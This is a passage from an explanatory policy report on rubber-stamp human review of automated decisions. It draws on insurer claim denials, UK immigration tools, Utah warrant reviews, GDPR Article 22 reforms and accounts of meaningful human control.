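|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 5 | 2,100 | 20 | 100% |
| Software introduced | 5 | 12,000 | 3.5 | 17.5% |
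| Two reviewers leave | 3 | 12,000 | 2.1 | 10.5% |
| Case load doubles | 3 | 24,000 | about 1 | about 5% |

The reviewers may remain just as conscientious, and the written procedure may still require them to consider each case individually. But even if good software halved the reading time to 10 minutes per case, for instance by putting the relevant documents in order, five reviewers could cover only 35% of 12,000 cases.

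Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem but remove much of the reason for automating. If checking a case takes as long as deciding it by hand, an office that reads every file saves no staff time and still pays for the software. So managers who bought the system to cut costs have a reason to tolerate quick reviews, unless the law requires them to provide enough staff.

### Cigna's batch denials

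Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents showing that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, used software to compare each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. The software marked mismatches for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

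The number of denials makes this account credible even without the timing data. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 280 working hours would have had about eight seconds for each claim.

One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had taken because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna's letter called the test "not medically necessary". Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified, and Cigna paid.

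PXDX also increased the number of denials. Former executives told ProPublica that rejecting a claim the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, it made more sense to pay the claim, so the cost of human review had protected patients with small claims even though nobody read their files.

Once a denial needed only a signature, small claims became worth refusing. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. An ordinary review of each denial would have cost more than that.

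Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. A doctor who stopped to request a file would have cleared fewer.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine claims and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX cases. He defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. That may be a good argument for automatic denials in some cases, but it gives no reason to have a doctor sign them.

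ProPublica later reported that a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents about the system. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans also sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna responded that it uses the technology to verify coding.

### Targets that follow the machine's estimate

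An employer can also set a target for how closely staff follow a system. UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, as InsuranceNewsNet recounts in *Minnesota judge*.

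For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applies to each patient, an employee who grants one extra day misses it. If it applies to the average, an employee who gives one patient four more days must cut nearly four days from other patients' stays. More time per case would not solve this, because an employee who studied a file for an hour would still have almost no freedom to depart from the estimate.

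With a target like this, the tool's accuracy also can't be judged by how often stays match its projections. If they almost always match, the tool may be predicting patients' needs very well, or staff may be ending stays on the projected dates.

The company denies that the tool decides anything. In Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs the tool, describes it as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be formally true even if STAT is right about the target. SCHUFA also said it only supplied information, but the Court of Justice of the EU looked at what the banks did with it.

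The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people.

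That order, issued on 9 March 2026, wholly or partly granted the families' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for turning the case into a class action. The two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could change its defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet reached the question of whether the tool determined who lost coverage.

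### Unequal effort between agreeing and disagreeing

Case-load pressure does more damage when disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer has 3.5 minutes per case but needs 10.5 minutes to reject an output, because a rejection requires a written explanation. Each rejection takes the time allotted for three cases, so if the employer counts completed cases, the reviewer has to confirm two others unread to stay on schedule. The fear of blame described earlier adds to the pressure to agree.

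The UK Home Office, the immigration ministry, uses a tool with this imbalance, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about IPIC through freedom-of-information requests, and describes the tool in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for enforcement measures, such as preparations for removal from the country. A caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.

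Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting the tool's recommendation but not for accepting it. In the version for removals, they must also update other databases after a rejection so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. They can change a rejection for 20 days but an acceptance for only five. After a week, a caseworker can therefore still use the tool to move a case towards enforcement but no longer to stop one.

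The Home Office had a sensible reason for requiring explanations, which according to the manuals help it find faults in the rules or the data. But it gets no such information when a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation, which is the error human review is supposed to prevent. The shorter period for changing an acceptance may simply let enforcement go ahead promptly.

The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot found that caseworkers accepted more recommendations than under the previous system. The recommendations may have improved, or caseworkers may have been checking them less carefully. The evaluation also found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often from the menu of reasons for rejection. This could be because the menu lacked the reasons they needed or because "not listed" was the quickest option.

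The Home Office says the tool helps route cases and does not make automated decisions, because humans review its recommendations. The manuals tell caseworkers to accept only appropriate recommendations, but according to Privacy International, they give no clear guidance on how to weigh factors such as a person's vulnerability against the case for enforcement.

In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International asks what will stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when they face backlogs and demanding targets, and rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. The concern is reasonable, but the group inferred it from manuals and did not observe caseworkers or measure how many wrong recommendations they accepted. Outsiders would struggle to do so because the Home Office has blacked out much of the material, which the ICO ruled it was entitled to do. Computer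 Weekly reports that Privacy International asked the ICO in August 2025 to investigate whether the tool is lawful.

The complaint also covers a tool that recommended whether people under GPS monitoring on immigration bail should stay on an ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. The training materials suggest that quality checkers could send a case back for amendment if the caseworker had chosen the handheld tracker, but only gave feedback if the caseworker had kept the ankle tag. Only the more lenient choice therefore risked creating extra work for the caseworker.

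In about three months of 2023, when the Home Office was using this tool in all cases, it carried out 1,768 regular monitoring reviews and ended monitoring in about 16 of them (0.9%). The tool could not recommend ending monitoring, so the low figure does not show that caseworkers were careless. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it improved efficiency, though Privacy International cites a May 2024 letter that refers to an automated recommendation.

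### Search warrants in Utah

Human reviewers can work very fast even when they have no algorithm to defer to. In the United States, police generally need a judge's approval to search a home. The officer submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (UConn Today, 2026) calls the study the largest quantitative analysis of warrants to date. The state's computer system recorded when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided it.

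Judges reviewed half of the applications in 3 minutes and 3 seconds or less, and more than one in ten in a minute or less. Excluding those that officers withdrew, they approved 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took 2 minutes and 50 seconds for an approval and 6 minutes and 54 seconds for a denial.

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. To read it in 2 minutes and 50 seconds, a judge would have to read about 345 words a minute, with no time left to think about it or prepare the warrant. Adults average about 238 words a minute when reading non-fiction. Lawyers probably read legal texts faster, and judges can skim standard passages, but de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

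A judge who reads affidavits in full should need more time for longer ones, but the correlation between word count and review time was only 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for other factors.

Most districts have one judge on call per shift, who also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, sometimes late at night. Across the state, police filed about 27 applications a day in 2017 and 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues think electronic filing contributed to the increase by making applications quicker and cheaper, so the software probably added to the judges' work even though it made no recommendations.

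Approving an application also takes less work than denying it, because a judge must give a reason for a denial, while the system fills in most of the warrant for an approval. This may explain some of the extra time that denials took, though judges presumably also looked longer at doubtful applications. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah to require judges to explain approvals in writing. That would make the effort more equal, unless judges began to paste in standard reasons.

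Mistakenly approving a warrant rarely has consequences for the judge, who is immune from claims for damages. If the warrant is invalid, courts can still admit the evidence as long as the police relied on the warrant in good faith. A denial, however, may annoy an officer the judge will have to work with again. The person whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the application, so they can't argue against it.

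The study doesn't show that volume caused the short reviews. In the 1980s, long before electronic filing, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median time of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. In Utah, some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, and approval rates within a district ranged from below 80% to nearly 100%. Habit and the judge's view of the task matter too. Former prosecutors, for example, took about two minutes longer and approved fewer applications.

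The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and that there were problems with its methods.

### Immigration appeals

In 2002, to clear a large backlog, the US Justice Department streamlined the work of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions. A single member instead of a panel of three would now decide most appeals. The reform also made it easier for that member to uphold a decision without giving reasons, while overturning one generally still required a panel. The department also planned to cut the board to 11 members.

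A board member could uphold a deportation order alone, in a line or two, but needed two colleagues to reverse it. IPIC had the same imbalance, and both bodies had backlogs. The reform kept the right to appeal, and a person still decided each case.

People who lost before the board could take their cases to the federal courts of appeals, where immigration cases rose sharply in the years after the September 2001 attacks. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the legal scholar Bert Huang, which showed that as immigration cases increased, the appeals courts he studied began to find fewer problems with trial courts' rulings in civil cases.

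This is better evidence about volume than the Utah figures, because the extra cases were unrelated to the civil ones. Trial judges might have happened to make fewer mistakes in civil cases just as the immigration cases arrived, but more likely the appeals judges had less time to look for them. The study also suggests that a backlog in one kind of case can weaken the review of another, which an organisation could easily miss if it measured each separately.

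Research on deadlines is less consistent. In 2020, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that federal judges decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes as a reporting deadline approached. Jonathan Petkun later confirmed that such deadlines speed judges up, but his results on mistakes were mixed.

### What a short review time proves

A very short review time is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the file. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that a Utah judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving the search of a massage parlour. At 250 words a page, the judge would have had to read over 5,000 words a minute to finish it.

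But the judge may have read the application before. Court officials told the newspaper that an officer may correct and resubmit an application the judge has already denied, or request several warrants based on the same facts. Also, some applications are simple. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood follow a standard form, and judges approved them in a median time of just under two minutes.

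These explanations don't account for the overall pattern, though they may well be right for individual cases. When de Figueiredo and colleagues excluded the drunk-driving warrants, the median time for an approval rose by only 21 seconds. Excluding resubmissions and near-identical affidavits also made little difference.

Review times do not show how many decisions were wrong, because officers may have learned what judges expect and submitted few bad applications. To look for errors, the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved applications. They found several troubling examples, including unconstitutionally vague warrants and affidavits with mistakes the judge had missed, but could not estimate how common such errors were across the state. Similarly, Cigna's review time of 1.2 seconds does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were mistaken, but it does show that no doctor assessed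 those patients' cases, which is enough to establish rubber-stamping.

More time helps a reviewer catch some errors, but not all. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke into Breonna Taylor's home with a warrant that allowed them to enter without knocking, and shot and killed her. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. Investigations later showed that officers had lied to obtain the one for Taylor's home, which the judge could hardly have discovered by reading more slowly. But a careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit contained little or no evidence that anyone there was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, as a no-knock warrant requires.

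Long review times are even harder to interpret, because the timer runs whenever a file is open on the screen, even if the reviewer has stepped away. In Utah the median review took three minutes but the average was about nine, even after the researchers had removed the most extreme cases. A reviewer who confirms nine cases in ten seconds each and leaves a tenth case open during an hour's lunch break averages more than six minutes per case.

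## Human review only for those who ask

The imaginary office in the previous section had five reviewers and could read 2,100 of its 12,000 files properly each month. Suppose it lets the software decide openly and reviews only the cases of people who object. If one person in twenty objects, the reviewers have 600 files a month and can spend 70 minutes on each. The reviewers may also stay more alert, because people who object are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision.

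This is a good argument for review on request, but the other 11,400 people get no human decision. Some of them will also have received wrong decisions, and nobody will review those unless the people affected find out and complain.

### How the exceptions lead to review on request

All three exceptions to the ban in Article 22 limit human review to people who ask for it. A lender that relies on the contract exception can have software refuse a loan, and its staff need not look at the application unless the applicant asks them to.

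Consent works the same way. An applicant ticks a box agreeing to an automated decision, and then has to ask for human review. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a lender that offers no other way to apply would struggle to show that the applicant had a choice. But an applicant who wants an answer today has a good reason to tick the box, and will probably think about human review only after a refusal.

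A law that authorises automated decisions can limit a whole population to human review on request. Germany's new paragraph 37a lets qualifying credit scores take effect first, with human review only if the applicant asks for it afterwards.

Legislators can instead let people ask for human review before an automated decision harms them. German tax offices may issue fully automated assessments, but the tax code gives taxpayers a field on the return in which they can explain why an official should look at it. Filling in the field takes the return out of the fully automated process before the office decides anything, though the taxpayer still has to ask.

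### Where people drop out

To get a wrong decision corrected, a person must learn that a machine made it, understand it well enough to dispute it, ask for a review in time, and reach a reviewer who looks at the case afresh. Even if only a few people drop out at each step, the losses add up. The table uses invented percentages to show what happens to 1,000 people whom a system has wrongly refused.

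| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a machine decided | 60% | 600 |
| Understand enough to dispute the decision | 50% | 300 |
| Ask in time | 40% | 120 |
| Reach a reviewer who looks afresh | 75% | 90 |

An organisation that studied only its complaints would find that 75% of complainants got a proper review, although 91% of the people it had wronged did not. Better reviewers could raise the number of wronged people who get a proper review from 90 to 120 at most. Telling everyone that a machine had decided their case would raise it to 150, if the other percentages stayed the same.

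Many people never learn that a decision about them was automated. Controllers must disclose solely automated decisions, but they can do so in a privacy notice that the applicant accepted weeks before the refusal arrived as an ordinary letter. An organisation with a nominal reviewer may not give even that notice.

Someone who does find out still needs a reason specific enough to dispute, such as a recorded unpaid debt from 2021, rather than just being told that their score was too low. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on explanations helps, but the applicant usually has to request the explanation as well. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to each request, plus a two-month extension if the request is complex. A person who first asks for an explanation and then for human intervention could therefore wait two months, or six if the controller uses both extensions, and someone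 else may have rented the flat by then.

Asking also takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the system, which people in difficulty often lack. Nick van Terheyden got Cigna to pay for his blood test after seven months, but he is a doctor and could judge that the test was justified. A driver or employee may worry about annoying the company that assigns their work. Review on request therefore tends to favour people used to dealing with institutions, even if the software treats everyone alike.

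The reviewer may then look at the same score and confirm it. Article 22 does not expressly require the reviewer to be new to the case or to decide without seeing the machine's output. But a complaint does give the reviewer a specific reason to suspect an error, which routine files lack. If the applicant sends a payslip that contradicts the record, even a hurried reviewer can start by checking that discrepancy.

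### Appeals against denied health claims

No comparable statistics seem to exist for Article 22, but the figures that American health insurers report to the government give an idea of how many people drop out. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses these figures.

In 2023, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. So of every 1,000 denials, about 96 were reversed at least in part and 883 were never appealed.

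People with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the 883 unchallenged denials could be much lower than the roughly four-fifths found among appealed ones. Even a much lower share could be worrying, because if 11% of the unchallenged denials were mistaken, there would be as many uncorrected mistakes as successful appeals.

Appeals are rarer still in health plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Many of these claims are for treatment the patient has already received, and some denials are for trivial reasons such as a duplicate bill. A doctor waiting for approval to treat a patient has more reason to appeal, which may explain part of the gap between the two systems.

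These figures are only a rough guide to what happens under Article 22. They measure how often people challenge insurers' denials, without separating automated denials from human ones. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document. Some patients get the treatment by submitting a new request instead of appealing, and others accept a denial because it was right. On the other hand, American patients often have a doctor who can argue for them and a letter that explains how to appeal. A rejected job applicant has neither, so the share of applicants who never challenge the decision could well be higher.

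### Brazil's veto

In Brazil, a person who asks for a review may not reach a human. The general data protection law, passed in 2018, originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. A provisional measure removed the words "natural person" that December. When Congress turned the measure into permanent law in 2019, it added a paragraph restoring the requirement, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July.

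The president justified the veto by arguing that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would disrupt credit assessment and reduce the supply of credit. However, the vetoed paragraph would have required the data protection authority to consider an organisation's size and the volume of its processing when setting the detailed rules, so the authority could have set lighter requirements for small firms. Congress let the veto stand.

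Brazilians can still request a review, and the controller must explain its criteria and procedures unless doing so would reveal trade secrets. If the controller withholds the explanation for that reason, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. But the controller can have software carry out the review. That may work if the person has corrected a wrong entry, since the second calculation will use the new data. If the data were right and the model was wrong for this person, running it again will produce the same decision.

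### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The United Kingdom kept the right to human review but largely removed the ban on solely automated decisions. The UK GDPR had the same Article 22 as the EU's until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine alone on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It can't base these decisions on a new ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime. It no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

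In return, the organisation must give people information about the automated decisions it has made about them. It must also let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The duty to inform could reduce drop-out at the first step if organisations put the information where people will see it.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Clicking a confirmation button would therefore not take a decision outside the rules. The word "solely" had left this point open to argument. Regulators had already read it as requiring meaningful human involvement to escape the rules, but Parliament has now put that standard into the statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

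The Act also reduces what an organisation gains from a nominal reviewer. Under Article 22, involving a human could make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful. Under the new rules the decision is usually lawful anyway, so pretending that a person made it only lets the organisation avoid providing the safeguards. An employer that rejects red-rated candidates unseen, like the one in the ICO's case study, can now admit doing so and offer them a review.

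The government argued that the old article was unclear and deterred organisations from using automation where it would help, and that the safeguards would still protect people. Critics, including the British campaign group Open Rights Group, objected that the change moves the burden from the organisation to the individual. They also disliked the power it gives ministers to specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use that power to rule out token review or to approve it for a whole sector.

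The Act makes organisations more honest about automation, but its protection now depends on people complaining, and few do. The Act's separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies contain an alternative. These bodies may withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, informing a suspect would obstruct an investigation, but they must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody asks.

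### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 made a smaller change in the same direction. It kept the three exceptions but reworded the opening of Article 22. The article would say that organisations may make automated decisions if one of those conditions applies, rather than give people a right not to be subject to such decisions.

"Not allowed unless" and "allowed only if" are logically equivalent, but the choice between them could matter in law, because judges usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may not read conditions for a permission the same way. The Court of Justice also relied on Article 22's existing structure when it called the article a prohibition in principle.

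The second, more concrete change concerned the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. The Commission wanted to make clear that a decision can be necessary even if a human could have made it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, added that a controller with several equally effective automated options should choose the least intrusive one. The Council of the EU (2026) reproduced this passage in a February working text. The passage compares automated options only with one another, so a controller could comply with it without considering a human reviewer.

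The EU's data protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on the package that month. Their best-known objection was to another part of it, the new definition of personal data. According to White, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow" the concept.

National governments were also sceptical. Their first compromise text removed the changes to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed, but part of the idea returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to national delegations, presents a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions, as several delegations had demanded, but moves the easier contract test into recital 38. An automated decision can pass this test even if a human could also make it.

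The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), in its draft of 22 June, contains the same clarification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes how much of the package had moved into recitals, and points out that these influence how judges interpret a law but do not bind like its articles. A court could therefore still find that a particular automated decision was unnecessary, but a controller could cite the clarification to argue otherwise.

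Governments did not adopt the June draft. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors agreed on a position on 21 October, and the Council circulated it as document 14756/26.

The wording on Article 22 in that document needs checking before anyone relies on it. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes late changes on trade secrets and burdens on small companies. White's summary of the GDPR changes does not mention Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the approach of April and June survived.

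The European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027, so the present Article 22 will apply for some time.

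### The case for simplification

Supporters argue that the contract exception is unclear and that clearer rules would cut costs without weakening protection. The June draft records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to lower standards. Irish ministers, whose government led the Council's negotiations in October, argued similarly for the whole agreed position.

They have a reasonable argument on the contract test. If an automated decision were necessary only when no human could make it, the exception would hardly ever apply, since bank employees assessed loans long before computers existed. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. The new recital could be seen as confirming a reading that regulators already use.

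But the recital goes further than the employer example, which depends on volume. A lender with ten applications a day could easily have an employee read them all. Under the recital, that ability would no longer be enough to defeat the lender's claim that automation was necessary.

The promised savings are hard to assess because the Commission's estimate, that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, covers far more than Article 22. Some businesses think governments have already given up too much. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

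### The critics' case

Critics' best evidence comes from applying the proposal to a dispute that workers have already won. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec reconsidered four workplace cases as if the amendments had been in force.

In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. The study argues that under the amended test, Uber could have replied that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with the drivers, even though employees could have made the decisions.

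A court might not accept this. Uber would still have to show that closing accounts automatically was necessary for the contract and not merely convenient. If it succeeded, the drivers would keep their right to human intervention, but they would have to request it after losing their accounts and their income.

The proposed limits on access requests, which the study also examines, could do more damage than the contract test. The drivers used such requests to get information that became important to their claims. The Commission's proposal could let a company refuse a request made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's June draft refers to an "abusive intention" that the controller can demonstrate, which might not cover a driver with a genuine grievance. Even so, a company could refuse the request and leave the driver to challenge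 that decision.

The two changes would reinforce each other. The easier contract test would leave more people dependent on asking for a review, and the limits on access would make it harder for them to find out what to ask about. Turki reports Ponce Del Castillo's warning that workers may lack proof even when their employer has monitored them illegally. The same could happen to a driver who knows a fraud alert is wrong but can't find out which trip triggered it.

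## What meaningful human control requires, and whether a nominal reviewer is worse than none

EU regulators, Dutch judges and the British Parliament all require "meaningful" human involvement. A bank can't work out from that word alone what its loan officers have to do. Much of the work on defining the word began in a debate about weapons.

### From weapons to loans

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must be able to understand, influence and answer for what a system does. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, introduced it in response to the UK government's promise that weapons would always remain under human control. The group is named after a treaty rule on new weapons, not an article of the GDPR.

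The group found the promise too weak, because someone always sets some parameters of a mission, however autonomous the weapon is. A Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires without human approval.

For each attack, Article 36 wanted the operator to have adequate information, including why the system suggested the target, and to take a positive action to start the attack. It also wanted the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control requires more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

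The group also insisted on control over individual attacks, since one approval can't cover several attacks that each need separate thought. The Cigna doctors who signed denials 50 at a time would fail this requirement too.

Others who adopted the term "meaningful human control" often dropped the reference to individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people might then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over a single attack. The same ambiguity matters in lending, where a bank's risk committee can closely control the scoring system while nobody controls the refusal of a particular applicant.

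According to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), people now use the term in many other contexts to mean the kind of control that avoids "responsibility gaps", in which no one is morally responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed it for weapons, extended it to self-driving cars, and consider it equally applicable to decisions based on machine learning. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control, because that person may lack the information or options to influence what matters. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

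Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the result would have changed if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

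A credit model can fail in the same way. Suppose it rejects people who have recently moved house, because movers in its data often had unstable incomes. It would then reject an applicant with a secure job who has just moved to a larger flat. That decision would be based on her move rather than her ability to repay, even if the model predicts well for most people.

The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. They may come from a designer, a legislator or the person who deploys the system, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it. Similarly, an insurer could have full control of software that refuses valid claims to save money. Such control protects an applicant only if the law requires the system to respond to her interests as well.

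Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the last to act. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. OQ's case had the same gap, since SCHUFA understood the score while the banks refused the loans.

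Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. A well-designed system with a knowledgeable manager who accepts responsibility for it could satisfy both, even if nobody looks at individual files.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Tracking and tracing concern a whole system and the people around it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the person who oversees the system. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and concludes that an effective overseer needs four things.

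Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a complaint that everyone ignores by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.

Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. An overseer may lack it if they are exhausted, or if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while taking other people's interests into account. An overseer who doesn't care fails this condition, as does a racist who uses the power to override admissions decisions to discriminate against applicants of colour.

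Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and they equate effective oversight with that responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who had no power, knowledge or self-control therefore does not deserve the blame for a wrong decision, even if they are responsible on paper.

The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much of each is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead measures oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm the overseers cause. This is a useful check because a reviewer could meet all four conditions and still miss errors that nothing in the file would reveal.

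### One loan reviewer, six conditions

Suppose a bank requires an employee, Jonas, to sign every automated refusal. His screen shows the applicant's name, the score and the cut-off. He can confirm the refusal or return the file, but returned files go back through the same software and come out unchanged. His bonus depends on how many files he clears, and he signs them all.

| Condition | What it would take | What his signature contributes |
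|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A different result if the applicant's real finances were different | Nothing, since he signs whatever the file contains |
| Tracing | Someone who understands the score and accepts responsibility for its use | A name, but no understanding |
| Causal power | A "no" that can stop the refusal | Nothing, since returning a file is a pseudo-option |
| Epistemic access | The file, the reasons for the score and some idea of when it fails | Nothing |
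| Self-control | Enough time and attention to make a decision and act on it | At most, evidence that he was able to click |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to get the decision right | Nothing, and his bonus gives him a reason not to care |

The signature satisfies one of Article 36's original requirements, a positive human action. It also looks like accountability, because the bank can say who approved the refusal. These are the easiest requirements to document, so a file full of signatures can make human control look stronger than it was.

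Fixing only one defect may change nothing. If the bank gives Jonas a working override but no more information, he won't know when to use it. If it gives him the file but not the override, he can see that a refusal is wrong but can't stop it. With both, and enough time, he might refuse to confirm a decision based on another person's debt. The bank's decisions would then reflect the applicant's finances more accurately than those its software makes alone.

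A reviewer's incentives could still undermine his oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager's duties conflict. A loan officer responsible for both fairness and low losses has the same problem.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

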